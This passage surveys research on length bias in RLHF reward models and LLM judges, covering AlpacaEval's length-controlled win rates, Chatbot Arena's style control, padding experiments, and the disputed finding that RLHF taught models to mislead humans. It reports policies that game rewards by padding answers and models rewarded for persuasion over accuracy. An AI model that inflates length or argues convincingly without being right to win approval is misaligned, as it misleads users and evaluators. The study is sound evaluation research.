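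They varied each part with prompts. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the usual information mass, the win rate dropped well below 50%. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered both. They also had the model answer the 805 AlpacaEval questions at five set lengths and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

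| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The first four rows fit the theory, but they would also fit a judge that favored answers for their length. The last row is harder to explain by length alone, because the longest answers won less often than those about 200 words shorter. The drop is only about 4 points, a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. Information alone doesn't explain the drop either, since information mass kept rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent, but they didn't measure desirability separately here, so the explanation is a guess.

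People also preferred longer answers, so the preference is not just a quirk of LLM judges. Hu and colleagues had 25 technology workers with expertise in language models compare GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with ones it was prompted to make detailed or concise. The detailed answers won 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same answers, both win rates were somewhat higher, at 65.8% and 16.0%. People preferred the detailed answers 56.0% of the time when they were compared with answers in the same length band, so about half of their lead over 50% remained.

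These raters were comparing answers for a study, and someone reading the answer on a phone while handling bleach might have chosen differently. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many requests the right length is undefined. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages, depending on the application and on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant, reading on a phone or sitting at a laptop. A preference pair that lacks this context still rewards one length over another.

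The paper proposes putting a length limit in the prompt, such as "300 words or less". Its benchmark adds a limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. Each limit is based on the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. This changes which model looks more helpful. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B won 34.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. With limits, and when compared with the shortest of the three answers instead, Llama-3-70B won 38.5% and the same version of GPT-4 Turbo won 29.9%.

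GPT-4 Turbo broke the length limit on 46% of prompts, compared with 10% for Llama-3-70B, but its writing hadn't got worse. Among answers that stayed within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 55% and Llama-3-70B about 43%, though these figures are rough because the two models kept to the limit on different prompts. Whether GPT-4 Turbo's extra words count for or against it depends on how long an answer the user wants, which most benchmarks don't specify.

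For some requests, the context hardly matters. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of prompts for which the shortest sufficient answer is ideal. The soft-boiled egg question from the first section is this kind of question, because "about six minutes" is a complete answer and anything more is excess.

Whether a reward model gives longer answers higher scores also depends on what people were judging in its preference data. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's data about which answers are less harmful. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for their three helpfulness reward models. The harmlessness model tended to give shorter answers higher scores, probably because refusals are short and rarely do harm.

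That supports the idea that length is a proxy for something people want, but it doesn't show that the reward model detects that thing. A harmlessness model could score refusals highly because they are cautious or because they are short. Singhal and colleagues found that answers eventually "started to look strange" when they trained a policy on this reward alone, which suggests that the reward favored some shallow features that people don't.

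### Padding with the content held fixed

If length helped only by carrying information, padding would not raise an answer's score. The repeated instructions in the bleach example would leave the score unchanged, or lower it because they waste the reader's time.

Judges do not reward the crudest padding. When Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. But a pasted copy may be easy to detect, and a judge may still reward padding that reads like normal prose.

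*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges released in 2024 and 2025 on that kind of padding. Each of the 50 test pairs contained an answer and a version that a model had expanded to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter, so it runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always called a tie would score 0.

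| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

A summary in the paper describes the preference as negative for all five judges, which contradicts these corrected figures. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, but the other three could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, and some of it may have made the answers easier to follow, so the pairs might not be perfectly equal in value.

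Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore favor longer answers whether or not the extra length adds information, so a win rate from either judge mixes a preference for information with a preference for length.

*AudioJudge* (2025) reports a similar bias in models that judge spoken answers. On pairs rated as ties, every model tested tended to prefer the longer recording. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems. Padding matters most when two answers are otherwise close, as answers from a policy and the SFT model it started from often are.

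A correlation between length and reward doesn't show that a reward model favors length itself, because longer answers may differ in many other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes using rewrites to measure the causal effect of an attribute. To apply the method to length, a researcher would have a language model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the shortened version, and would compare the rewards of the two rewrites. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would be misleading, since the rewriting model also fixes typos and changes the tone. Both rewrites have been through the model, so the effect of these other changes should cancel out.

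The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. A model told to shorten an answer may drop the warning about ammonia, and one told to lengthen it may add a different fact.

Content is easier to control in mathematics, because a correct solution stays correct when it is padded. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school problems. For each problem, they had a language model produce a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, with and without the padding. If padding has no effect, the two rates should be equal.

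All five reward models had a significant gap between the two rates, but not all in the same direction. The oldest design, a small OpenAssistant model, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions had ordinary lengths, but it picked the correct one at a high rate when that solution was padded. The model was rewarding the padding, since it couldn't tell right from wrong without it. This rules out the strong form of the view, that length matters to reward models only because longer answers carry more information.

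Several newer models made the opposite error. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A user might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but not a wrong one just because it is brief. (If the padding sometimes introduced mistakes, part of the penalty was deserved.)

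Fein and colleagues therefore want a reward that doesn't change with length when correctness stays the same, which is different from a reward that is unrelated to length. A reward model could meet a similar standard for the bleach question by giving credit for the warning and none for repeating the instructions. It could still score long answers higher on average, because more of them would contain the warning.

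## Whether the gain survives a fairer measure of helpfulness

Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward may have matched the learned one partly because their judge favored long answers. Researchers have tested how much of RLHF's gain remains when they correct LLM judges for length, use human judges instead, or use tests with right answers.

### Taking length out of the win rate

AlpacaEval is a popular benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

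P(model m beats opponent b on prompt x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, just as the Bradley-Terry formula does with a difference in rewards. The sum has three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the opponent, which is the same on every prompt.
- φ · tanh(d/s) is the effect of length. Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function flattens out as its input grows, so the second 500 extra characters add less than the first 500. Each model has its own φ.
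- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x is the effect of the prompt. γ_x describes how hard the prompt is for the opponent, and the ψ values describe how much that matters for each model.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability for every prompt. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model's general advantage is −0.4 and its φ is 0.8. On one prompt, the prompt term is 0.1, the model's answer is 600 characters longer than the opponent's, and s is 600. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The three terms sum to 0.31, giving the model a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance falls to 43%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

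Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by adding a request to the prompt for either a concise answer or as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw: normal | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: normal | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
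| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, a much larger gain than most of those from RLHF in earlier sections. The controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction worked less well for some other models. Claude 2.1's controlled win rate still rose by 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts. Measured in Bradley-Terry scores, the correction removed nearly 80% of the swing for GPT-4 Turbo but only about 40% for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. Part of the swing ought to remain, because a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. Nobody knows how large that part is, so the table can't show how close the correction comes to perfect.

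### Two ways to get the correction wrong

The regression estimates φ from how a model's results vary from prompt to prompt, which can remove too much or too little.

If a policy adds useful warnings, like the one about bleach and ammonia, on half of the prompts, its answers there might be longer than the opponent's and win 70% of the time. On the other half, its answers might be as long as the opponent's and win 50%, for a raw win rate of 60%. Even if the judge ignores length completely, this policy's longer answers will win more often. Leaving the prompt term aside, the regression's length term will absorb the whole advantage, and the controlled win rate will be 50%, which erases a real gain of 10 points. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long, but that assumption doesn't hold for someone who wants the warning.

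If a policy pads every answer by about the same amount, the difference in length hardly varies, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the policy's general advantage. Dubois and colleagues also penalize large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute more of the effect to the general advantage. If the judge favors padding, most of its benefit would then remain after the correction. RLHF tends to lengthen answers of all kinds, so this error may be the more common one when the method is applied to RLHF.

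Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to stop developers from cutting every losing answer down to a few characters and leaving the good ones alone. The losses would then look like an effect of being short. When they tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the controlled one was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, so the trick still works to some extent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also leaves open whether models can game the controlled score.

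### What happened to the leaderboard

The best evidence that length control improves AlpacaEval is that it brings the benchmark's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate the role of chance, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive but not conclusive.

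Still, GPT-4 Turbo probably had a stronger preference for long answers than the voters did. If voters had cared about length as much, removing its effect from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts should have made the two rankings agree less, but they agreed more.

Dubois and colleagues report that open models trained with RLHF dropped the most in rank. The table shows some of the changes on the March 2024 leaderboard. The last three models in the table all used PairRM, a small reward model.

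| Model | Characters | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the opponent) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |

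On raw win rates, the Snorkel model was 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus and 19 points ahead of the older GPT-4. With length control, it was 10 points behind Claude and level with GPT-4. This small open model's apparent win over Claude 3 Opus was mostly a difference in length. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have exploited AlpacaEval's bias. This could happen without bad intent, because a developer who tries several training runs and keeps the highest-scoring model will tend to pick one that writes long answers.

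The leaderboard doesn't show how much of RLHF's gain came from length, because that requires length-controlled win rates for the same model before and after training. Length control can shrink the gain because it raises the win rates of most SFT models, which write much shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, and lowers those of long-winded RLHF models.

The experiments with GR³ included both measurements. Plain GRPO slightly improved Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate and lowered Qwen3-4B's, while GR³, which mildly penalizes length, modestly improved both.

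### What human voters reward

Human voters also respond to length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran, estimated the effect. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to its votes. For style control, LMSYS added four features of the answers to the same regression: length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature it used the relative difference between the two answers,

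(a − b) / (a + b)

and then normalized it. An answer of 520 tokens therefore counts as only slightly longer than one of 500 (0.02), while 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference (0.33).

Unlike AlpacaEval, LMSYS estimated one length coefficient for all models together. Because LMSYS applies this average effect of length to every model, the correction still works on a model that pads every answer equally. The drawback is that a model whose extra words are unusually useful is marked down as much as one whose extra words are filler.

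The coefficients depend on which features are in the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If LMSYS normalized each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gives an otherwise equal model a 56% chance of winning, while one standard deviation more lists gives it less than a 51% chance. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression omits length, because answers with lists are also longer and the list coefficient then includes the effect of length.

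A model that was one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win about 58% of votes against an equally good opponent. Singhal and colleagues' PPO policies also won about 58% of comparisons with the SFT model on two of their three datasets. The match is a coincidence, since the judges and models were different, but style effects among human voters are large enough to account for a gain of the size RLHF papers report.

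Style control changed the overall ranking of August 2024 as follows. Models with similar scores share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell well behind it. ChatGPT-4o kept first place under every version, so its lead can't have come from these four features alone. For Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting made a bigger difference than controlling for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A feature with a small average effect can still matter for a model whose responses use it much more or much less than other models' responses do.

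LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, working through a reasoning problem makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, and the regression attributes part of that benefit to style. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, which would separate the effect of style from the effect of correctness.

The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, still uses style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable up to July 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also from LMArena, extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena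 began counting votes from some ordinary chat sessions and had to correct for two new biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

These corrections don't cover everything that can distort the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data let some developers overfit their models to the site.

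In June 2026 Arena also started ranking models on agent tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, instead of by votes alone. Extra paragraphs probably help a model less in this ranking, but the measures had other flaws. For example, the score for responding to correction originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

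### The same model before and after RLHF

Chatbot Arena can't isolate the effect of RLHF because it compares finished assistants from different companies. In early summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, people instead judged summaries from models of the same size with and without RLHF. Length explained only about a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage, and the model was ahead at every summary length they examined.

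Several details make this better evidence than most later studies offer. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The models always output their most probable next token, so RLHF's gain can't come from fewer random mistakes.

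Labelers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models did better than the supervised ones on all four. Their largest advantage was in coverage, which a longer summary naturally improves. Length is a less likely explanation for the gain in accuracy, because each additional statement could be wrong. The ratings may not be fully independent, though, since a labeler who likes a summary may rate it higher on all four.

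Stiennon and colleagues then had the models summarize news articles, which they hadn't been trained to do, and estimated how much each model's rating rose with every 100 extra characters. "Highlights" are the human-written summaries from the news sites.

| Source of summary | Characters | Rating (1–7) | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| RLHF, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
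| Supervised, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| RLHF, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Highlights | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gain would remain at equal length. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised one and wrote 48 more characters. At the supervised model's rate, those 48 characters account for 0.18 points, or 22% of the gain. At the RLHF model's rate, they account for 0.42 points, or 50%. So between half and about four fifths of the gain remains, depending on which rate is used. For the smaller model, the same calculation leaves between 40% and 68%.

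Summary quality rose more with each extra character for the RLHF models than for the supervised models, as one would expect if RLHF had taught models to choose better material and not just to write more. These rates come from comparing a model's longer summaries with its shorter ones, so they could also reflect differences between the articles being summarized.

In the last row of the table, copying an article's first three sentences got a higher rating than any of the trained models. It also beat the highlights by 0.69 points, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the lead would have been only 0.14 at equal length. The labelers had reason to mark down the highlights, which often left out a key point or included claims that weren't in the article. But the estimate suggests that most of the lead came from the copied text having more room to cover the story, even though the labelers were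 carefully trained.

These results come from a task where length is limited and useful, since a 48-token summary has little room for padding, while a chatbot's answer has more. AlpacaFarm is closer to ordinary chatbot use, but its 11-point gain with human judges is not corrected for length. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers, so the gain at equal length is probably no more than 11 points.

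In AlpacaFarm, the policy trained on simulated feedback improved only when rated by the LLM judge. Length bias can't fully explain this, because people also preferred longer answers. The policy had presumably learned to match preferences particular to the simulated annotators.

### Approval and accuracy

A judge's verdict may still be wrong for other reasons after it is corrected for length. *Style Outweighs Substance* introduced SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests, to check whether models that LLM judges prefer also do better on more concrete measures of alignment, and found no correlation. This fits the experiments in which Weng and colleagues' policies scored much higher with GPT-4.1 as the judge but lower on IFBench, where a program checks the answers.

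*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code, and the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

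If ordinary RLHF does this, it is a more serious problem than length bias, because correcting for word count would not reveal it. But other researchers who wanted to build on the work later inspected the code and found that the models had much less information than the paper suggested.

During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could read about 4,096. In most cases the text that was kept didn't contain the answer. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check it against the story. The policies in the rerun eventually gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released chose "B" for 88.5% of questions.

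The reviewers then repeated the story task, using a reward model trained on general human preferences. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer policy model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy after RLHF reached about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, which is no better than guessing between two options. The reward also rose, so reward and accuracy no longer conflicted.

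When the reviewers cut the stories again but kept the new model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower, yet it no longer declined as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or on answering without reasoning, as well as on the missing text, and the reviewers didn't separate the first two. Some of the improvement in their corrected run may come from learning the required format, because early in training many responses ended before giving an answer.

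Wen and colleagues replied that training code often truncates its inputs. They also defended hiding the story from the reward model, arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article either. That reasonably describes some real supervision, but it makes the result narrower. Their experiment shows what RLHF can do when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to be right, which makes better persuasion almost the only way to raise the reward.

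The review has gaps too, since it didn't repeat the human ratings, the programming experiment or the story task with a reward model trained for it. It casts serious doubt on the claim that standard RLHF misleads people, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The main lesson for helpfulness gains is that RLHF can't be expected to improve accuracy unless the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones. A human win rate wouldn't have shown whether the original policies had learned to read the story better.

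### What to ask of a reported gain

Suppose a developer announces that RLHF raised a model's win rate from 30% to 42% on 805 prompts and concludes that the model is more helpful. A reader can check that conclusion with a few pieces of information, most of which are easy to report.

If the judge was an LLM, the evaluation should also include a second judge from a different company and at least a small human comparison. A policy trained on GPT-4's preferences and then judged by GPT-4 has an advantage that it won't have with users. The 30% should also be the SFT model's win rate, not the base model's.

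The report should give the average answer length before and after training, counting only the text shown to the judge. If length rose from 300 words to 310, it is unlikely to explain a 12-point gain, though formatting might. If it rose from 300 to 600, the reader needs length-controlled win rates for both models. A human comparison at matched lengths, as in ODIN, is better because it doesn't rely on a regression to estimate how the judge would have rated answers that neither model wrote.

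A simple baseline shows how hard the gain was to get. The easiest is to give the SFT model the instruction that Dubois and colleagues used, "Answer with as much detail as possible." Suppose that alone raises its win rate to 38%. One added sentence would then have produced 8 of the 12 points. With 805 prompts, the remaining 4 points are only about 1.6 standard errors if the two win rates are treated as independent, so they might be due to chance. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers is nearly as easy. A full training run with a length-only reward takes more compute but comes closest to the original process, and a run with random rewards shows how much the training itself contributes.

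Finally, the developer should test the same two models on tasks that have right answers and where a longer response can't earn extra credit, such as multiple-choice questions, programs that must run, and instructions that a script can check. If accuracy stays flat while the win rate climbs, the developer should claim only that the judge prefers the new answers. The tests must also suit the purpose of the training. An unchanged mathematics score would be weak evidence against a policy trained to write clearer letters. For that kind of work, a careful human comparison at equal length may be the best measure available.

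## Why reward models learn length, and whether better ones do so less

During RLHF the policy learns whatever the reward model scores highly, so the growth in length probably starts with the reward model. Singhal and colleagues concluded this in 2023, after finding that changes to PPO could limit the extra length but not remove it. But their reward models were small and their preference data were noisy. If those limitations caused the reliance on length, it should fade as models and data improve, but it should persist if length is simply the easiest pattern to find in people's choices.

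Later evidence suggests that when current reward models compare answers to the same question, their scores depend on length much less than the 2023 scores did. But length still affects the scores, and some models now give correct answers lower scores for being long.

### A weak pattern in the data and a strong one in the scores

In all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the longer answer is the preferred one only slightly more than half the time. The table shows the accuracy of always picking the longer answer and the accuracy of their trained reward models. The last column is the average correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

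| Dataset | Always pick the longer | Reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model beats guessing by 11.5 points and the length rule beats it by 5.7, so counting tokens could account for about half of the reward model's gain over guessing. That share is 48% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

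WebGPT has the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation because the correlation measures how closely the score follows length, regardless of how large the differences in score are. A reward model that had learned only length would have a correlation close to 1, even if the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of just 0.23 in reward. On WebGPT, the reward model learned little else that predicted people's choices, so this weak signal dominated its scores.

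Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small preference for length. The policy can go beyond the length differences in the data and keep adding words as long as they raise the score by more than they raise the KL penalty.

### What the reward models were confident about

To see how this reliance develops, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data. After every pass except the first, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score for each pair. The average of these differences is the model's confidence on that pair, and a negative value means the model scored the wrong answer higher on average. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and checked how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one.

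Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned almost nothing from them. The preferred answer was usually longer when confidence was high and shorter when it was strongly negative, so in the strongly negative pairs the reward model had usually favored a longer answer that people had rejected. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset where almost none of PPO's reward gain remained among answers of equal length.

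Any score that depends heavily on length would produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain where the dependence comes from. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model learns mostly from a few easy pairs, in which length happens to predict the preferred answer, while the rest add mostly noise. They tested this by retraining on roughly half of the pairs, keeping those on which the model had low confidence. On WebGPT, the correlation with length only fell from 0.72 to 0.67. On Stack, it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 59.5%, so the discarded pairs must also have taught the model something useful.

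They also tried the reverse, cutting the uncertain middle of the data and training on the rest. The results were much the same as with the full set. A small number of easy pairs therefore seems to be enough to teach a reward model to rely on length, but leaving them out doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues had more success with two other changes to the data. One, length balancing, removes pairs until length no longer predicts the preference. If the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, balancing drops 100 of the 500. It evens out the counts in the same way for every other difference in length.

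Random pairing adds 25% more comparisons to the dataset. Each new comparison labels the rejected answer to one question as better than an answer to a different question. If the question is about soft-boiled eggs, a mediocre answer about eggs is labeled better than an excellent one about bathroom tiles. Either answer may be longer, so the reward model has to check whether the answer fits the question.

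The table shows how these changes affected the reward models and the policies that PPO trained with them. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the new policy to standard PPO.

| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's tokens | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
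| WebGPT, random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model barely better than guessing, and the paper gives no results for a policy trained with it. Random pairing, by contrast, halved the correlation with length without hurting accuracy, and PPO then produced answers that were 91 tokens shorter and did about as well with the judge.

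The Stack results are the best evidence that reward models learn length because of their training data. With the same model size and algorithm, balancing the data by length produced a policy that beat standard PPO 57% of the time while averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. The reward model evidently could learn something other than length from the Stack pairs once length no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

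The correlation was harder to reduce on RLCD, where it was still 0.62 after balancing. This may be because deliberately unhelpful replies lack detail whatever their length. A reward model that learns to reward detail will still score long answers higher on average, as it should if the detail is useful. But with either change to the data, the policy lost to standard PPO. Random pairing even made its answers longer, although the reward model's correlation with length had fallen by a third.

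### Changing PPO instead

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and restrain the policy. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of doing so:

- Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation, which evens out the rewards over training.
- A higher KL penalty is the tripled one from the comparison by length band.
- A length penalty adds (1 − len(y)/N) · σ to the reward, where N is a chosen length and σ is the recent standard deviation of rewards. An answer of N tokens gains nothing, a shorter one earns a bonus, and a longer one loses reward.
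- Dropping long answers replaces any answer over a threshold with another from the same batch, so training never reinforces it.

The next table gives each policy's average answer length and its win rate against standard PPO. A dash marks runs that failed because the reward didn't rise during training.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
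| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Higher KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Dropping long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | – | – |

Four of the six attempts to penalize or drop long answers failed completely. Without length as the easiest way to raise the reward, PPO often couldn't find another. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model and earned less reward than standard PPO.

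The most informative run is reward scaling on WebGPT, which cut the average answer by 102 tokens compared with standard PPO. The average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.05, losing 43% of standard PPO's gain over the SFT model, which scored −0.45. Yet the win rate against standard PPO was 49%, which is no measurable loss. The extra tokens in standard PPO's answers had raised the reward without improving the win rate, even though the judge tends to favor long answers.

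The share of the reward gain that came from length also stayed about the same under these changes. The changes can therefore limit how much PPO lengthens outputs, but they don't alter the reward model it optimizes against. This is why Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reward model.

### Subtracting length from a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a trained model's scores instead. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of average score against length over many answers, giving the most weight at each point to answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score.

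In the soft-boiled egg example, the short answer scored 0.5 and the padded one 1.7. Suppose that answers as short as the first average 0.2 and answers as long as the second average 1.6. Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The short answer now scores higher because it beats the average for its length by more.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. When longer answers contain more useful information, the curve includes the reward for that information too, and the correction removes it.

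Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. In August 2024, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.29, and the correction reduced it to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, because reward models use different scales and a penalty that is right for one is far too weak or too strong for another. Combining the correction with that penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and the few models that got worse lost no more than about a point.

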